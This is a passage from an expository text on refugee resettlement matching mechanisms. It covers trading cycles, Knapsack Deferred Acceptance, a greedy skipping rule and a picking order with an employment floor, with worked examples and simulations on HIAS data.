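The procedure can also miss a swap between two families. Suppose Ines holds one of Birch's three places and the Karims hold the other two, while the Lopezes hold both of Cedar's places. Ines and the Karims both want to go to Cedar, and the Lopezes want to go to Birch. The two couples could swap and leave Ines where she is.

If Birch points to Ines first, the loop runs from Ines to Cedar, to the Lopezes, to Birch and back to Ines. This loop isn't feasible, because Ines's departure would free only one place. Birch therefore rejects the Lopezes permanently, which rules out a swap between the couples, and everyone stays where they are. If Birch points to the Karims first, the loop contains the two couples and is feasible, so they trade.

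Delacrétaz and colleagues turned this observation into a rule. Each town should point to the families in its own endowment before any others, taking those with greater needs first. If needs are monotonic, the mechanism then improves on every endowment that isn't chain-efficient.

To see why, suppose a town rejects family f under this rule. The town would have had no room for f even if the largest of its own families that could still move had left. No other single departure would have freed more space, so f could not have moved there as part of any chain. If the procedure ends with everybody where they started, every family has received such a rejection from every town it prefers to its own, so there was no chain to begin with.

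The rule requires monotonic needs because otherwise "largest" has no clear meaning. In the example with bedrooms and school places, one family would free more bedrooms by leaving, while another would free more school places.

Towns don't have to agree with this pointing order. Neither strategy-proofness nor individual rationality depends on local priorities, so the agency can leave the towns' real lists out and have the computer point by size. The result matters in practice because the resettlement agency HIAS was running Annie MOORE in 2019 with family size as its only service. An agency in that position could offer families a chance to trade, correctly tell them that misreporting their preferences won't help, and be sure of finding an improvement if a chain exists.

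However, the procedure guarantees only one improvement. Further chains may remain when it ends, and by the first impossibility theorem, no strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism can always continue until none remain. The procedure also cannot make exchanges that require two families to leave a town together. Delacrétaz and colleagues left open which strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism is the most efficient.

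The number of trades also depends on how many families the agency places at once. A trade requires families in the same batch who want each other's towns and fit into each other's places. An agency that assigns families every week or two may find few such families in each batch, and waiting for a larger batch would keep people in camps longer.

### What an endowment protects

When the endowment is based on predicted employment, no family ends up in a town it likes less than the one it starts with, but trades can lower total expected employment. In the earlier three-town example, trading cycles would let Ada and Ben swap towns even though this lowers the expected number of jobs. An agency with an employment target would have to decide beforehand whether to accept such losses or restrict the towns that a family may trade into.

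The protection also depends on how accurate the ranking is. Delacrétaz and colleagues put the number of American resettlement localities at about 250, far more than a family could rank one by one. They suggest inferring a likely ranking from the features each family wants, as Jones and Teytelboym had proposed for Britain. If the inferred ranking is wrong, the algorithm may move a family to a town the family would like less than its endowment. Families could guard against this if the agency told them their starting town and let them decline to trade.

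Delacrétaz and colleagues see another use for the procedure where families' preferences differ widely and towns' priorities do too. An agency could assign the starting places according to local priorities and then let families trade. A family with high priority in a town would keep its place there unless it preferred to go elsewhere. Towns have no similar protection, because a trade may bring them a family that is low on their priority list.

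## Deferred acceptance for towns, and tests on HIAS data

Trading cycles protect a town's priorities only loosely, because families can trade them away. Delacrétaz and colleagues suggest that if local priorities had more weight, families may find the result fairer, and communities may be more willing to keep taking refugees because they have some control over who arrives. They therefore based their other two mechanisms on deferred acceptance (DA). DA always finds a stable assignment when every applicant takes up one place, but a stable assignment may not exist when families differ in size.

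### A market with no stable assignment

An assignment is stable in this model if no family prefers another town that has room for it alongside the higher-ranked families already there. Lower-ranked families don't count toward the town's capacity, because their places could go to the family that prefers the town.

Delacrétaz and colleagues give an example with four families and four towns, in which the only service is places for people. With names added, it looks like this:

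| Family | Size | Ranking, as far as it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | Cedar, Birch |
| The Karims | 2 | Birch, Dale, Ash |
| Jamal | 1 | Birch, Cedar |
| Omar | 1 | Birch, Dale |

| Town | Places | Local priorities, as far as they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | 2 | Ines, the Karims, Jamal, Omar |
| Cedar | 1 | Jamal, Ines |
| Dale | 2 | Omar, the Karims |
| Ash | 5 | Any order |

In a stable assignment Ines must be in Cedar or Birch, because she comes first on Birch's list and could object to anything worse. Suppose she is in Cedar. Jamal must then be in Birch, since otherwise he could claim her place in Cedar. But the Karims outrank Jamal in Birch and could claim both places there, so this assignment isn't stable.

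If Ines is in Birch instead, the Karims no longer fit, so the other place must go to Jamal, who is next on the list. That leaves Cedar empty, and Ines would rather be there, so this case doesn't give a stable assignment either.

When each applicant takes one seat, an applicant who displaces another fills the seat they leave, so a school never has a reason to go back to someone it has rejected. Here Ines displaces a couple but fills only one of their two places, so Birch has room for Jamal again after rejecting him.

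A stable assignment may be hard to find even when one exists. Delacrétaz and colleagues note that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so the computing time of known methods grows very rapidly with the size of the problem, as it does for tests of Pareto efficiency. Their 2016 draft included an algorithm that finds a stable assignment whenever there is one, but its computing time grows in the same way.

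A stable assignment may also not exist when two American doctors apply to hospitals as a couple, though the obstacle there comes from the applicants and not from the hospitals' limits. The same can happen with trainee teachers in Slovakia and Czechia, who each teach two subjects out of three at schools with a separate limit for each subject.

Two conditions together guarantee a stable assignment. Needs must be monotonic, meaning that a family needing more of one service never needs less of another. All towns must rank families with different needs in the same order, for example with larger families first. An agency can then run ordinary DA for the largest families, run it again for the next size down, and so on. Delacrétaz and colleagues consider the second condition too strong for resettlement. Even if every town ranked families by their chance of finding work, those chances would differ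 from town to town.

### A weaker protection for priorities

An agency could instead accept some empty places and require only that no family has justified envy. Such an assignment always exists, because leaving every town empty meets the requirement. Delacrétaz and colleagues also prove that one of these assignments is at least as good for every family as any of the others.

It can be very wasteful, however. They describe a town with 99 ordinary places and one place for someone with a rare medical condition. Suppose two patients with the condition are at the top of the town's list, followed by 100 people who need ordinary places. The first patient gets the special place. The second can't use an ordinary place, but would have justified envy of anyone lower on the list who moved in, so all 99 ordinary places stay empty.

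To avoid this kind of waste, Delacrétaz and colleagues proposed a condition that they called weak envy-freeness in 2019 and interference-freeness in the 2023 version. With ν for families' needs and κ for towns' limits, as before, family f may live in town ℓ only if

ν(f, s) + Σ ν(g, s) ≤ κ(ℓ, s)

for every service s that f uses. The sum covers every family g that ranks above f in ℓ and either lives there or would prefer to. In the medical example, the patients need no ordinary places, so their claims no longer keep 99 other people out.

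If an assignment breaks this condition, the families with stronger claims have what the 2019 paper calls strong envy. A family strongly envies another if it prefers the other's town and ranks higher there, and if the town couldn't provide what the other family needs after meeting all the higher-ranked claims.

An interference-free assignment can still leave usable places empty. If it leaves none empty, it is stable, but a stable assignment may not exist. Delacrétaz and colleagues think some waste is tolerable because the next group of arrivals can use the empty school or training places, though this means a delay for a family waiting in a camp.

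### Knapsack Deferred Acceptance

The mechanism that finds the best interference-free assignment for families was originally called Cascading Multidimensional Deferred Acceptance. Its current name is Knapsack Deferred Acceptance (KDA). It has three steps:

1. Every family proposes to its favourite town among those that haven't rejected it.
2. Each town checks every proposing family against the inequality above. The sum now covers all higher-ranked families that are proposing to the town or that it has already rejected. The town provisionally keeps families that pass and permanently rejects the others.
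3. If any town has rejected a family, the families propose again. Otherwise the provisional places become final.

The main change from ordinary DA is that rejected families continue to count towards a town's limits. In the four-family example, KDA runs as follows:

1. Ines proposes to Cedar, and the other three families propose to Birch. The Karims fill Birch, which rejects Jamal and Omar.
2. Jamal proposes to Cedar, where he outranks Ines, so Cedar rejects her. Omar proposes to Dale, which keeps him.
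3. Ines proposes to Birch. She is first on its list, and the Karims no longer fit.
4. The Karims propose to Dale. Omar outranks them and takes up one of its two places, so Dale rejects them.
5. The Karims propose to Ash, which has plenty of room.

KDA places Ines in Birch, the Karims in Ash, Jamal in Cedar and Omar in Dale. Birch has one place left, which is too few for the two Karims. Jamal and Omar would both like it, but KDA leaves it empty because the Karims have a stronger claim to Birch.

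All four families would do better if Ines went to Cedar, Jamal and Omar to Birch, and the Karims to Dale. Trading cycles would produce this assignment. Ines and Jamal trade their priorities in Birch and Cedar, which leaves one place in Birch. The Karims don't fit, so Omar takes that place and the Karims go to Dale.

The Karims would do better under this than under KDA, but they would also have a legitimate complaint, because they rank above both Jamal and Omar in Birch and would fit if those two left. KDA respects this claim, even though that leaves the Karims in a town they like less. But trading cycles don't always do better for everyone, as the school example with three seats showed.

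### Why honesty isn't always safe

The Karims can get Dale under KDA by falsely claiming that it is their favourite. Jamal and Omar then both fit in Birch, Ines keeps Cedar, and the procedure ends after one round. The Karims get their second choice instead of their third, and the other three families get their first.

The Karims' honest proposal to Birch hurt them because it displaced two people, Jamal and Omar. Jamal went to Cedar and displaced Ines, who then displaced the Karims from Birch. Omar went to Dale, the Karims' next choice, and kept them out. In ordinary DA, a proposal can displace only one applicant, so it can't start two chains of rejections that both harm the proposer.

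Economists call the missing property cardinal monotonicity, which means a town never keeps fewer families when more apply. Birch would keep two families if only Jamal and Omar applied, but just one if the Karims applied too. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof mechanism can always find the best interference-free assignment.

They therefore designed a second version, now called Threshold Knapsack Deferred Acceptance (TKDA), in which towns use thresholds to decide which families to keep. TKDA is strategy-proof and interference-free, but if everyone reports preferences honestly, no family does better under it than under KDA.

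The example suggests why making it safe to report preferences honestly can leave places unused. Birch can't keep Jamal or Omar alongside the Karims, who outrank them both. To ensure that an application from the Karims never reduced the number of families it kept, Birch would have to reject either Jamal or Omar even if the Karims never applied, holding back a place for a family that might not want it.

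### Skipping a family that doesn't fit

In September 2026, Ehlers and Yenmez proposed a way to use more of these empty places. In one case from their simulations, Los Angeles has room for three children and three adults. It first takes a couple, which leaves room for three children and one adult. The next family on its list has three children and two adults, so it doesn't fit. The family after that, a parent with one child, would fit.

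KDA keeps the parent and child out to protect the claim of the larger family, which can't move in anyway. Ehlers and Yenmez call the larger family a "priority blocker". Blockers can't occur under an ordinary quota, where each applicant takes one place, because if there is room for anyone, there is room for the next applicant on the list.

Under their greedy rule, a town goes down its list, admits every family that fits alongside those it has already admitted, and skips the rest. (This is not the greedy rule that HIAS first used for its weekly batches.) The full procedure works like this:

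1. One at a time, families without an offer propose to their favourite town among those they haven't tried.
2. Each town keeps a record of everyone who has ever proposed to it. Whenever a new proposal arrives, it applies the greedy rule to the whole record, so a family it turned away earlier may now get an offer.
3. When nobody has any more proposals to make, each family chooses its favourite among the offers it holds.

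In the four-family example, the rejections happen much as before until Ines proposes to Birch, which then has all four families on its record. Birch admits Ines, skips the Karims and admits Jamal, which leaves no room for Omar. Jamal also has an offer from Cedar, but he prefers Birch.

| Family | KDA | Greedy rule | Trading cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Birch (2nd choice) | Birch (2nd) | Cedar (1st) |
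| The Karims | Ash (3rd) | Ash (3rd) | Dale (2nd) |
| Jamal | Cedar (2nd) | Birch (1st) | Birch (1st) |
| Omar | Dale (2nd) | Dale (2nd) | Birch (1st) |

Jamal does better than under KDA and nobody does worse. The Karims still rank above him in Birch, but they wouldn't fit alongside Ines even if he left, so their complaint is weaker than it would be under trading cycles. But Cedar is now empty although Ines would prefer it, so the greedy rule hasn't removed all the waste.

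Ehlers and Yenmez prove that, if families report honestly, the greedy rule never leaves any of them worse off than KDA. If it did, some family would be the first to propose to a town it likes less than its KDA town. Its KDA town must have rejected it. Until then, no family had proposed to a town it liked less than its own KDA town, so every family that had proposed to the rejecting town liked that town at least as much as its own KDA town. KDA guarantees that the rejected family fits alongside all the higher-ranked families in that group. The town would therefore have had room for the family whichever of them the greedy rule had admitted, so it can't have rejected the family.

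### Real families, invented preferences

In the 2023 version of their paper, Delacrétaz and colleagues used HIAS data to simulate mechanisms that match by preference. They concluded that these mechanisms could improve the match, respect local priorities and encourage families to report honestly. Ehlers and Yenmez used the same data to compare KDA and TKDA with their greedy rule.

The data cover 329 families and 20 towns from fiscal 2017. For each family, they include the number of children, adults and seniors, the towns that could support it, and its predicted employment in each town. The towns' capacities are based on actual resettlement.

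The data don't include what the families wanted, because nobody had asked them. Every preference in these tests comes from a formula:

u(f, ℓ) = δV(f, ℓ) + βY(ℓ) + γE(f, ℓ).

Here V is family f's predicted employment in town ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Y is a random number for the town that is the same for every family, and stands for its general popularity. E is a random number for each pair of family and town, and stands for personal taste. Families rank the towns by u. The weights δ, β and γ give four kinds of preferences:

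- popularity alone, so that all families agree about the towns they could live in;
- personal taste alone;
- predicted employment and personal taste, with equal weight;
- predicted employment and popularity, with equal weight.

The towns' rankings are artificial too, as each town simply ranks families by predicted employment.

Ehlers and Yenmez drew 100 sets of preferences of each kind. They ran every mechanism with a single limit on the total number of people, and again with separate limits on children, adults and seniors. Because the greedy rule's result can depend on the order in which families propose, they averaged it over 12 random orders.

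| Mechanism | Families placed | Average rank of town | Predicted employment | Families with strong envy | Families that prefer a town with room for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, one service | 91.9% | 5.43 | 79.0% | 0% | 40.8% |
| TKDA, one service | 57.0% | 11.76 | 63.6% | 0% | 80.4% |
| Greedy rule, one service | 93.3% | 5.04 | 79.2% | 9.3% | 14.8% |
| KDA, three services | 79.9% | 7.66 | 80.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
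| TKDA, three services | 44.5% | 13.94 | 57.7% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Greedy rule, three services | 90.6% | 5.53 | 83.7% | 51.8% | 11.8% |

A family with no place counts as having received its 21st choice. Predicted employment is given as a percentage of the highest total that any feasible assignment could achieve.

With three services, the greedy rule leaves about 31 of the 329 families without a town, KDA about 66 and TKDA about 183. An agency that has agreed to sponsor these families could accept the KDA or TKDA results only if it had another way to place the families left over. Relaxing the ban on justified envy to interference-freeness helps only a little. KDA places 79.9 per cent of families, compared with 76.1 per cent for the best assignment with no justified envy.

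These differences depend heavily on the separate limits for children, adults and seniors. When the only limit is on the total number of people, KDA and the greedy rule place almost the same share of families. Since HIAS's own software counted only family size, the smaller difference may be closer to what the agency would have seen.

TKDA does badly because it protects both honest reporting and priorities. Protecting honest reporting alone doesn't always lead to such poor results. Ehlers and Yenmez point out that the comparison covers only one strategy-proof mechanism. The version of trading cycles for families without an endowment is also strategy-proof, and it doesn't hold back places.

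Ehlers and Yenmez's comparison leaves out trading cycles. Because trading cycles are Pareto-efficient, no family would prefer a town that still had room for it, so they would score zero in the last column, but they could still produce strong envy.

If all families ranked towns by popularity alone, trading cycles wouldn't produce any trades. A town can only point to a family that wants that town or a more popular one, so a loop can never lead from a more popular town back to a less popular one, and each loop contains just one family and one town. The most popular town fills up from the top of its list, skipping families that don't fit, and then the next town does the same. This is very close to the greedy rule, so the two would probably give similar results. Where families' tastes differ, trades could change the outcome considerably.

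### Who gains and who is passed over

With three services, the greedy rule gives 25.9 per cent of families a town they prefer to the one they would get under KDA. No family does worse in any of the 9,600 simulated runs, as the theorem requires. But the gains and the strong envy vary with the assumed preferences:

| Preferences | Better off than under KDA | Extra families placed, in percentage points | Families with strong envy |
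|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 33.3% | 11.3 | 83.0% |
| Personal taste | 21.9% | 11.5 | 21.3% |
| Employment and taste | 19.0% | 8.5 | 26.7% |
| Employment and popularity | 29.5% | 11.4 | 75.9% |

When families agree about which towns are best, they apply to the same ones, and more of them get stuck behind families that don't fit. Skipping the families that don't fit then helps more people, but it also passes over more claims. Under the two kinds of preferences that include popularity, a family with strong envy envies more than seven others on average and 78 in the worst case.

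Strong envy doesn't mean that the greedy rule has harmed a family, since KDA would have given it nothing better. The priorities in these tests are employment forecasts, so strong envy means only that a family has lost out to one with a lower predicted chance of work in that town. Many people would find this acceptable, especially as the greedy rule raises total predicted employment with three services. The same figures would be much harder to defend if a town's priorities reflected medical need or relatives nearby.

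Real preferences might not resemble any of the four kinds. Refugees from the same country often want to live near one another, so preferences probably cluster by community. Families from one community would then compete for the same few towns, while other families went elsewhere. The simulations also place all 329 families at once, whereas HIAS places families in small weekly batches. The percentages therefore help compare mechanisms under the stated assumptions, but they don't show how many real refugees would be happier.

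The greedy rule also falls well short of the largest possible improvement on KDA. With three services, an assignment that left nobody worse off than under KDA could benefit 123 families on average, and the greedy rule reached about 70 per cent of that number. Ehlers and Yenmez also tried moving families afterwards, one at a time, into preferred towns that had room. In the four-family example this would send Ines to Cedar, Omar to Birch and the Karims to Dale, which is the result of trading cycles. In the simulations it achieved much less, raising the share of families better off than under KDA from 25.1 to 26.2 per cent. (The first figure differs slightly from 25.9 because this test used a single order of proposals.)

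### Manipulating the greedy rule

A family can sometimes gain under the greedy rule by adding a town it doesn't want to its list. Its proposal there displaces another family. The displaced family's next proposal causes the first family's preferred town to reconsider its record and make an offer. The lie is risky because the first family could end up in the unwanted town.

Ehlers and Yenmez tested about 775,000 false rankings by computer to see whether families in the simulated markets could gain by lying. For each set of preferences, they tested up to 20 families with poor results, changing one family's reported ranking at a time. They found a lie that helped the family in 10 of the 400 markets with one service and in 16 of the 400 with three. On average, these lies got the family a match about three positions higher in its true ranking.

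These are minimum figures, because the search covered only some families and some lies. But the search used everyone's preferences, which a real family would have to guess, so most families would probably have no practical way to find a lie that helps them. Even so, an agency using the greedy rule couldn't promise families that honesty is always best, as it could with trading cycles. Nor could it expect to find a strategy-proof mechanism with the same benefits. Ehlers and Yenmez prove that whenever a town's limits and priorities break certain conditions, there is a market containing that town in which no strategy-proof mechanism does at least as well as the greedy rule for every family. All 20 HIAS towns break those conditions when they rank families by predicted employment.

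With one service, an agency can make it safe for families to report their preferences honestly by changing the priorities. If every town ranks smaller families first and breaks ties in the same way, the greedy rule becomes serial dictatorship, with the smallest families choosing first, and is also Pareto-efficient. In the simulations, this change placed 3.1 per cent more families and improved the average rank of a family's town from 5.04 to 3.46, but lowered predicted employment by 3.6 per cent.

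Large families were hurt the most. Of the families with five or more members, 61.6 per cent did worse than under priorities based on employment, compared with 0.9 per cent of people on their own. On average, 6.5 fewer of these families got a place.

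## A picking order with a minimum employment level

In the tests on HIAS data, every town ranked families by predicted employment, which is an indirect way to raise employment. A government could instead set a minimum for the average predicted employment of all the families it places, and let the families choose towns in turn as long as that minimum can still be met. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2022) presents a mechanism of this kind, which is serial dictatorship with a minimum employment level. The paper calls it a constrained priority mechanism, but "priority" here means a family's place in the picking order.

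Two of the three had helped to develop outcome-based placement in 2018. They now wanted it to use what refugees know about themselves, and they wanted governments to accept the result. Acharya and colleagues explain that governments want refugees to support themselves, and fear that free choice would spread them unevenly and create ethnic enclaves. Olberg and Seuken independently worked out almost the same mechanism in 2019 and describe it in *Enabling Trade-offs in Machine Learning-based Matching for Refugee Resettlement* (2022).

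### The check before each choice

The government first sets the floor, ḡ, which cannot be higher than the best average that any assignment could reach. A random draw then puts the n families in order. When family i's turn comes, the computer checks every town ℓ that still has a place. Write g_i(ℓ) for the family's predicted employment there, P for the total predicted employment of the families already placed, and R for the highest total that everyone else could reach in the places left over. The family may have ℓ only if

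(P + g_i(ℓ) + R) / n ≥ ḡ.

The family gets its favourite among the towns that pass. At least one town always passes, because the previous family's choice left some way to place everyone else and still meet the minimum employment level.

The earlier three-town example had these chances of work:

| | Ranking | Hill | Lake | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Lake, Hill, Port | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Ben | Hill, Lake, Port | 60% | 50% | 20% |
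| Cleo | Hill, Lake, Port | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Suppose average predicted employment must be at least 40 per cent, and Ada, Ben and Cleo pick in that order. Ada's first choice is Lake, where her chance of employment is 20 per cent. If she went there, the best average would come from sending Ben to Hill, at 60 per cent, and Cleo to Port, at 30 per cent. That average is about 37 per cent, so Ada cannot have Lake. If she goes to Hill, her second choice, the average can reach 43 per cent, so she is placed there. Ben then gets Lake and Cleo gets Port, which is the assignment with the highest predicted employment.

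Lake meets a floor of 36 per cent, so Ada goes there, Ben goes to Hill and Cleo again goes to Port, as they would if they chose freely. The lower floor gives Ada and Ben their first choices but lowers the expected number of jobs by 0.2.

Finding R requires solving a standard assignment problem, for which fast methods have existed since the 1950s. These methods assume that every family takes up one place. Olberg and Seuken note that adding family sizes and special services to the check would make it NP-hard. As with Annie MOORE, this hardness may matter little for small batches.

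### Families with few preferences

A refugee who has never been to the country may have an opinion about three towns and none about the other forty. The mechanism therefore lets families rank only the towns they care about and treats all the others as tied for last place.

A family goes on hold if it ranked no towns or if none of the towns it ranked passes the check. After the other families have chosen, the computer places all the families on hold together to maximise predicted employment. Until then, they count among "everyone else" in the check. Families who don't mind where they live therefore leave more room for other families' choices.

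This works as intended only if a family is indifferent among the towns it leaves out. Suppose a form has space for ten towns, and a family has clear preferences among thirty. If its ten favourites are all popular and it draws a late turn, it may go on hold and end up in its thirtieth choice. It might do better by replacing its tenth choice with a less popular town that it likes almost as much. Limiting the length of the list can therefore reward tactical choices, which the mechanism is supposed to make pointless.

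### Why honesty is safe

As in ordinary serial dictatorship, a family cannot gain by misreporting its ranking, because the ranking does not affect which towns pass the check at its turn. That depends on the choices of earlier families, the places left and the employment predictions.

The proof of efficiency is by contradiction. Suppose another assignment also met the floor, left no family worse off and made at least one better off. Take the first family in the picking order that would gain. Every earlier family that chose a town must have the same town in both assignments, because it is equally well off in both and has no ties among the towns it ranked. Since the other assignment meets the floor, the town this family prefers was still compatible with the floor at its turn. The mechanism would have given the family that town, so no such assignment can exist. Economists call the result constrained-efficient,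 because an assignment that misses the floor may still be an improvement.

If families strictly rank all the towns, both properties also follow from the general result in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* on choosing in turn, because a minimum employment level is another limit on who can go where.

The guarantee covers rankings, not the personal details that go into the predictions. If Ada could convince officials that she had a skill in demand in Lake, her predicted employment there would rise and Lake might pass the check.

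Setting the floor as a share of the best achievable total, as Olberg and Seuken do, gives refugees another reason to misreport. If everyone reports honestly, the best total in the example is 1.3 jobs. A floor of 90 per cent of that is 1.17, and Ada cannot have Lake because the total would then be 1.1. If she hides a qualification and her predicted chance of a job in Hill falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the best total drops to 1.2 and the floor to 1.08, so she can have Lake. With a fixed floor of 40 per cent, hiding the qualification would gain her nothing.

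The government should also commit to the floor before it sees the rankings. Acharya and colleagues suggest that it could instead compare the projected results for a series of floors and choose the assignment it likes best. But a family's report could then influence the floor, and the proof assumes it can't.

### An assignment that no order can reach

Without a floor, some picking order leads to every Pareto-efficient assignment. Acharya and colleagues found that this is no longer true when there is a floor. Two families and three towns with one place each are enough to show why. Suppose the floor is 45 per cent, and the families have these preferences and chances of work:

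| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | A (30%) | B (45%) | C (60%) |
| Family 2 | A (30%) | C (45%) | B (60%) |

If family 1 chooses first, it can have A, because family 2 could still go to B and bring the average up to exactly 45 per cent. Family 2 would prefer C, but the average would then be 37.5 per cent, so it has to go to B. Family 1 gets its first choice and family 2 gets its last. If family 2 chooses first, the reverse happens.

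Sending family 1 to B and family 2 to C also gives an average of 45 per cent, and both families get their second choice. This assignment is constrained-efficient too, since neither family could move up to A without violating the minimum employment level or pushing the other down to its last choice. Many people would think it the fairest of the three. But no picking order produces this assignment, because whoever chooses first will take A if A passes the check.

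### What a floor does to trading cycles

Delacrétaz and colleagues had already proposed trading cycles for refugees, so Acharya and colleagues considered adding a minimum average employment level to top trading cycles (TTC). The obvious way is to start from the assignment with the highest predicted employment and carry out trades until the next one would push the average below the minimum. Everyone who hasn't traded by then keeps their starting place.

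They describe a case with three people and three places in which this rule rewards lying. Person 1 starts in A, person 2 in B and person 3 in C, and the floor is 50 per cent. The following percentages fit the case:

| | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | B, C, A | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Person 2 | A, B, C | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Person 3 | A, C, B | 60% | 20% | 80% |

If everyone is honest, person 1 points to B and the other two point to A. The only loop is a swap between persons 1 and 2, which would reduce the average from 80 to 40 per cent. The procedure therefore stops at once, and person 1 keeps A, their last choice.

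Suppose person 1 claims to like C best. Persons 1 and 3 now form a loop, and their swap gives an average of about 67 per cent, so it goes ahead. Person 1 gets C, their true second choice, because they didn't ask for B.

A less strict rule would cross B off person 1's list and let them point to C next. That would solve the problem in this case but not in general. Roth's proof depends on people losing nothing by waiting, but with a minimum employment level, other people's trades can use up the permitted loss of employment while someone waits.

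The five-trader housing market shows how. Suppose trader 5 likes h4 best, and the floor leaves room for either the three-way exchange or a swap between traders 4 and 5, but not both. If trader 4 truthfully asks for h1 first, the three-way exchange is the only loop in round one. Clearing it uses up the room, so trader 4 can't get h5 in round two. If trader 4 asks for h5 straight away, both loops form in round one, and trader 4 gets h5 if the organiser happens to clear that loop first.

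Under serial dictatorship, each family chooses once from the places that the minimum employment level still allows, without waiting for a trading partner. Acharya and colleagues report that every simple modification of TTC they tried lost strategy-proofness, became too hard to compute, or both, but they don't claim that no suitable version exists.

### Towns as competitors

Deferred acceptance requires towns to rank families, and Acharya and colleagues considered two ways of doing this. Towns could report their real preferences, but some might discriminate against certain nationalities, which governments would find politically difficult. Alternatively, each town could give its highest rankings to the families most likely to find work there. The towns would then compete for the most employable people, and it isn't clear why a national government would want that.

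The three-town example supports their second objection. If each town ranks people by their chance of finding work there, deferred acceptance sends Ben to Hill, Cleo to Lake and Ada to Port, with an average chance of 40 per cent. Hill takes Ben over Ada because his chance there is 60 per cent and hers is 50. But Ben's chance would be nearly as good in Lake, while Ada's would be much lower anywhere else. The towns' rankings ignore how people would do elsewhere, so the average is lower than a central assignment could achieve.

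In simulations with 100 families and the 26 Swiss cantons, Olberg and Seuken found that both TTC and deferred acceptance satisfied families' preferences well when cantons ranked families in this way, but neither could guarantee any particular level of employment. With the picking order, about 2.4 times as many families got their first choice when predicted employment was allowed to fall 10 per cent below its maximum.

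They also tested an alternative that gives points for higher-ranked places and finds the assignment with the most points among those that meet the minimum employment level. It multiplied the number of families who got their first choice by about 4.3. It isn't strategy-proof, though a family would need to know a good deal about the predictions and other families' rankings to manipulate it. The simulations assume that every family is honest, which favors this mechanism more than the picking order. All the preferences and employment chances were artificial.

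### The test on 561 families

Acharya and colleagues also applied their mechanism to the American test group from the 2018 study, which consisted of 561 families who arrived in 2016, with 919 working-age members. The locations' capacities again matched actual arrivals, but a family's employment score was now its working-age members' average chance of having a job.

Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from the moves of earlier arrivals. The records showed whether a refugee had left the first location within 90 days. From this information, the researchers predicted how likely each new family was to leave each location, using models like those for employment. They then ranked the locations for each family, assuming it would most prefer the one it was least likely to leave. They kept the order of each family's top ten locations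 and treated the rest as tied.

The mean correlation between a family's preferences and its predicted employment was 0.03. A family was hardly more likely to find work in the places where it would probably stay than in other places. The correlation between different families' preferences was 0.67, so many of them wanted the same locations.

Low floors made no difference because the families' choices met them anyway. In a version that used complete rankings, the share of families who got one of their top three locations stayed near 30 per cent until the floor reached roughly 40 per cent. It then fell more and more steeply, to roughly 10 per cent as the floor approached 50 per cent. A random draw among 40 locations of equal size would give 7.5 per cent of families a top-three location, so families' preferences counted for very little at the highest floors.

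A minimum of around 40 per cent is more promising. These refugees' actual employment rate was 34 per cent, so if the predictions are right, the agency could have raised employment and still let families choose almost freely. But the predictions may suffer from the winner's curse, which would make the minimum unreliable too.

How much a minimum employment level restricts families' choices also depends on their preferences. Acharya and colleagues simulated 100 families and 100 single places with varying preferences. When families tended to prefer places where they were likely to find work, the minimum could be much higher before it restricted their choices. The near-zero correlation between preferences and employment chances in the American data therefore matters a great deal, and it depends entirely on preferences inferred from moves.

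### Can departures show what people want?

Leaving a town is hard, so it is probably some evidence of a refugee's preferences. But 90 days is a short time, and refugees who leave the area during this period may lose their reception services. Some of those who disliked a town would have stayed for that reason, or because they couldn't afford to go. The records also don't show whether those who left would have been happy in the town the model ranks first for them.

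The method may also exaggerate how much families agree. The researchers fitted a separate model for each location, so a location that many people had left would tend to get a high predicted rate of departure for everyone. The model could not account for individual families' unusual preferences, which make it worth asking families and are the most likely to let two families gain from a trade.

Acharya and colleagues tried to correct for the cost of moving. They fitted a second model that used local conditions to predict departures, including unemployment, income, rents, welfare spending and the share of people from the refugee's own country. The model also allowed for lasting differences between locations. They trained it only on refugees without ties, because the agency had chosen where those people started. They then ranked locations by how much lower a family's predicted departure rate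 was in the first model than in the second.

With this correction, the share of families who got a top-three location fell from roughly 15 per cent to 5 per cent as the minimum employment level rose. The general pattern was the same: the share changed little when the minimum was low and fell steeply when it was high.

However, the correction also removes part of the preference that the researchers wanted to measure, because low rents and a large community from the same country are reasons to like a town as well as reasons why people don't move away. For example, the method would treat some of the attraction of Lewiston's Somali community as an obstacle to moving. The test shows that the mechanism runs on real data, but its percentages are weak evidence of what families would gain.

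### Who should choose first

A random order is easy to defend, but some orders satisfy more families than others. Acharya and colleagues ran the mechanism with 100 different orders on a random sample of 100 families from the same data. They then looked for a way to pick a good order without using the families' reports, because using the reports would give families a reason to lie.

One method is to let the families whose chances of work vary least between locations pick first. Wherever such a family goes, average employment hardly changes, so giving it its favourite place does little to reduce the margin above the minimum. In the three-town example, Cleo picks first. With a minimum of 40 per cent, she gets her first choice, Hill, while Ben gets Lake and Ada gets Port. On the sample of real families, this order achieved a substantial part of the possible gain, while the reverse order generally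 did worse than a random one.

Another method is to use the preferences of earlier arrivals to predict what families will want, and then choose the order that works best for those predictions. This worked well in the sample only when the predictions were very accurate.

Both methods could systematically put people of certain backgrounds at the end of the order. If the chances of finding work for refugees with a degree or a rare language vary widely between towns, as they might, these refugees would always choose late. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that the order might need further limits.

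### An average or a guarantee

The floor applies to the average, so it doesn't guarantee any particular family a minimum chance of work. When the floor was 36 per cent, Ada took Lake, where she had a 20 per cent chance of work, and Ben's good prospects in Hill made up for it. Ada at least chose her town. In the two-family example, the family that chose second at least got the town where it was most likely to find work. Cleo ended up in Port, which she liked least and where her chance of a job was lower than in Hill.

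A government could instead set a personal minimum, so that a family could choose only among towns where its own predicted employment reached a certain level. In the two-family example, a personal minimum of 45 per cent would rule out A for both. Each family would then get its second choice, regardless of which chose first. The average floor could never produce this assignment. Families would still lose nothing by reporting their preferences honestly, because a personal minimum is another limit on who can go where.

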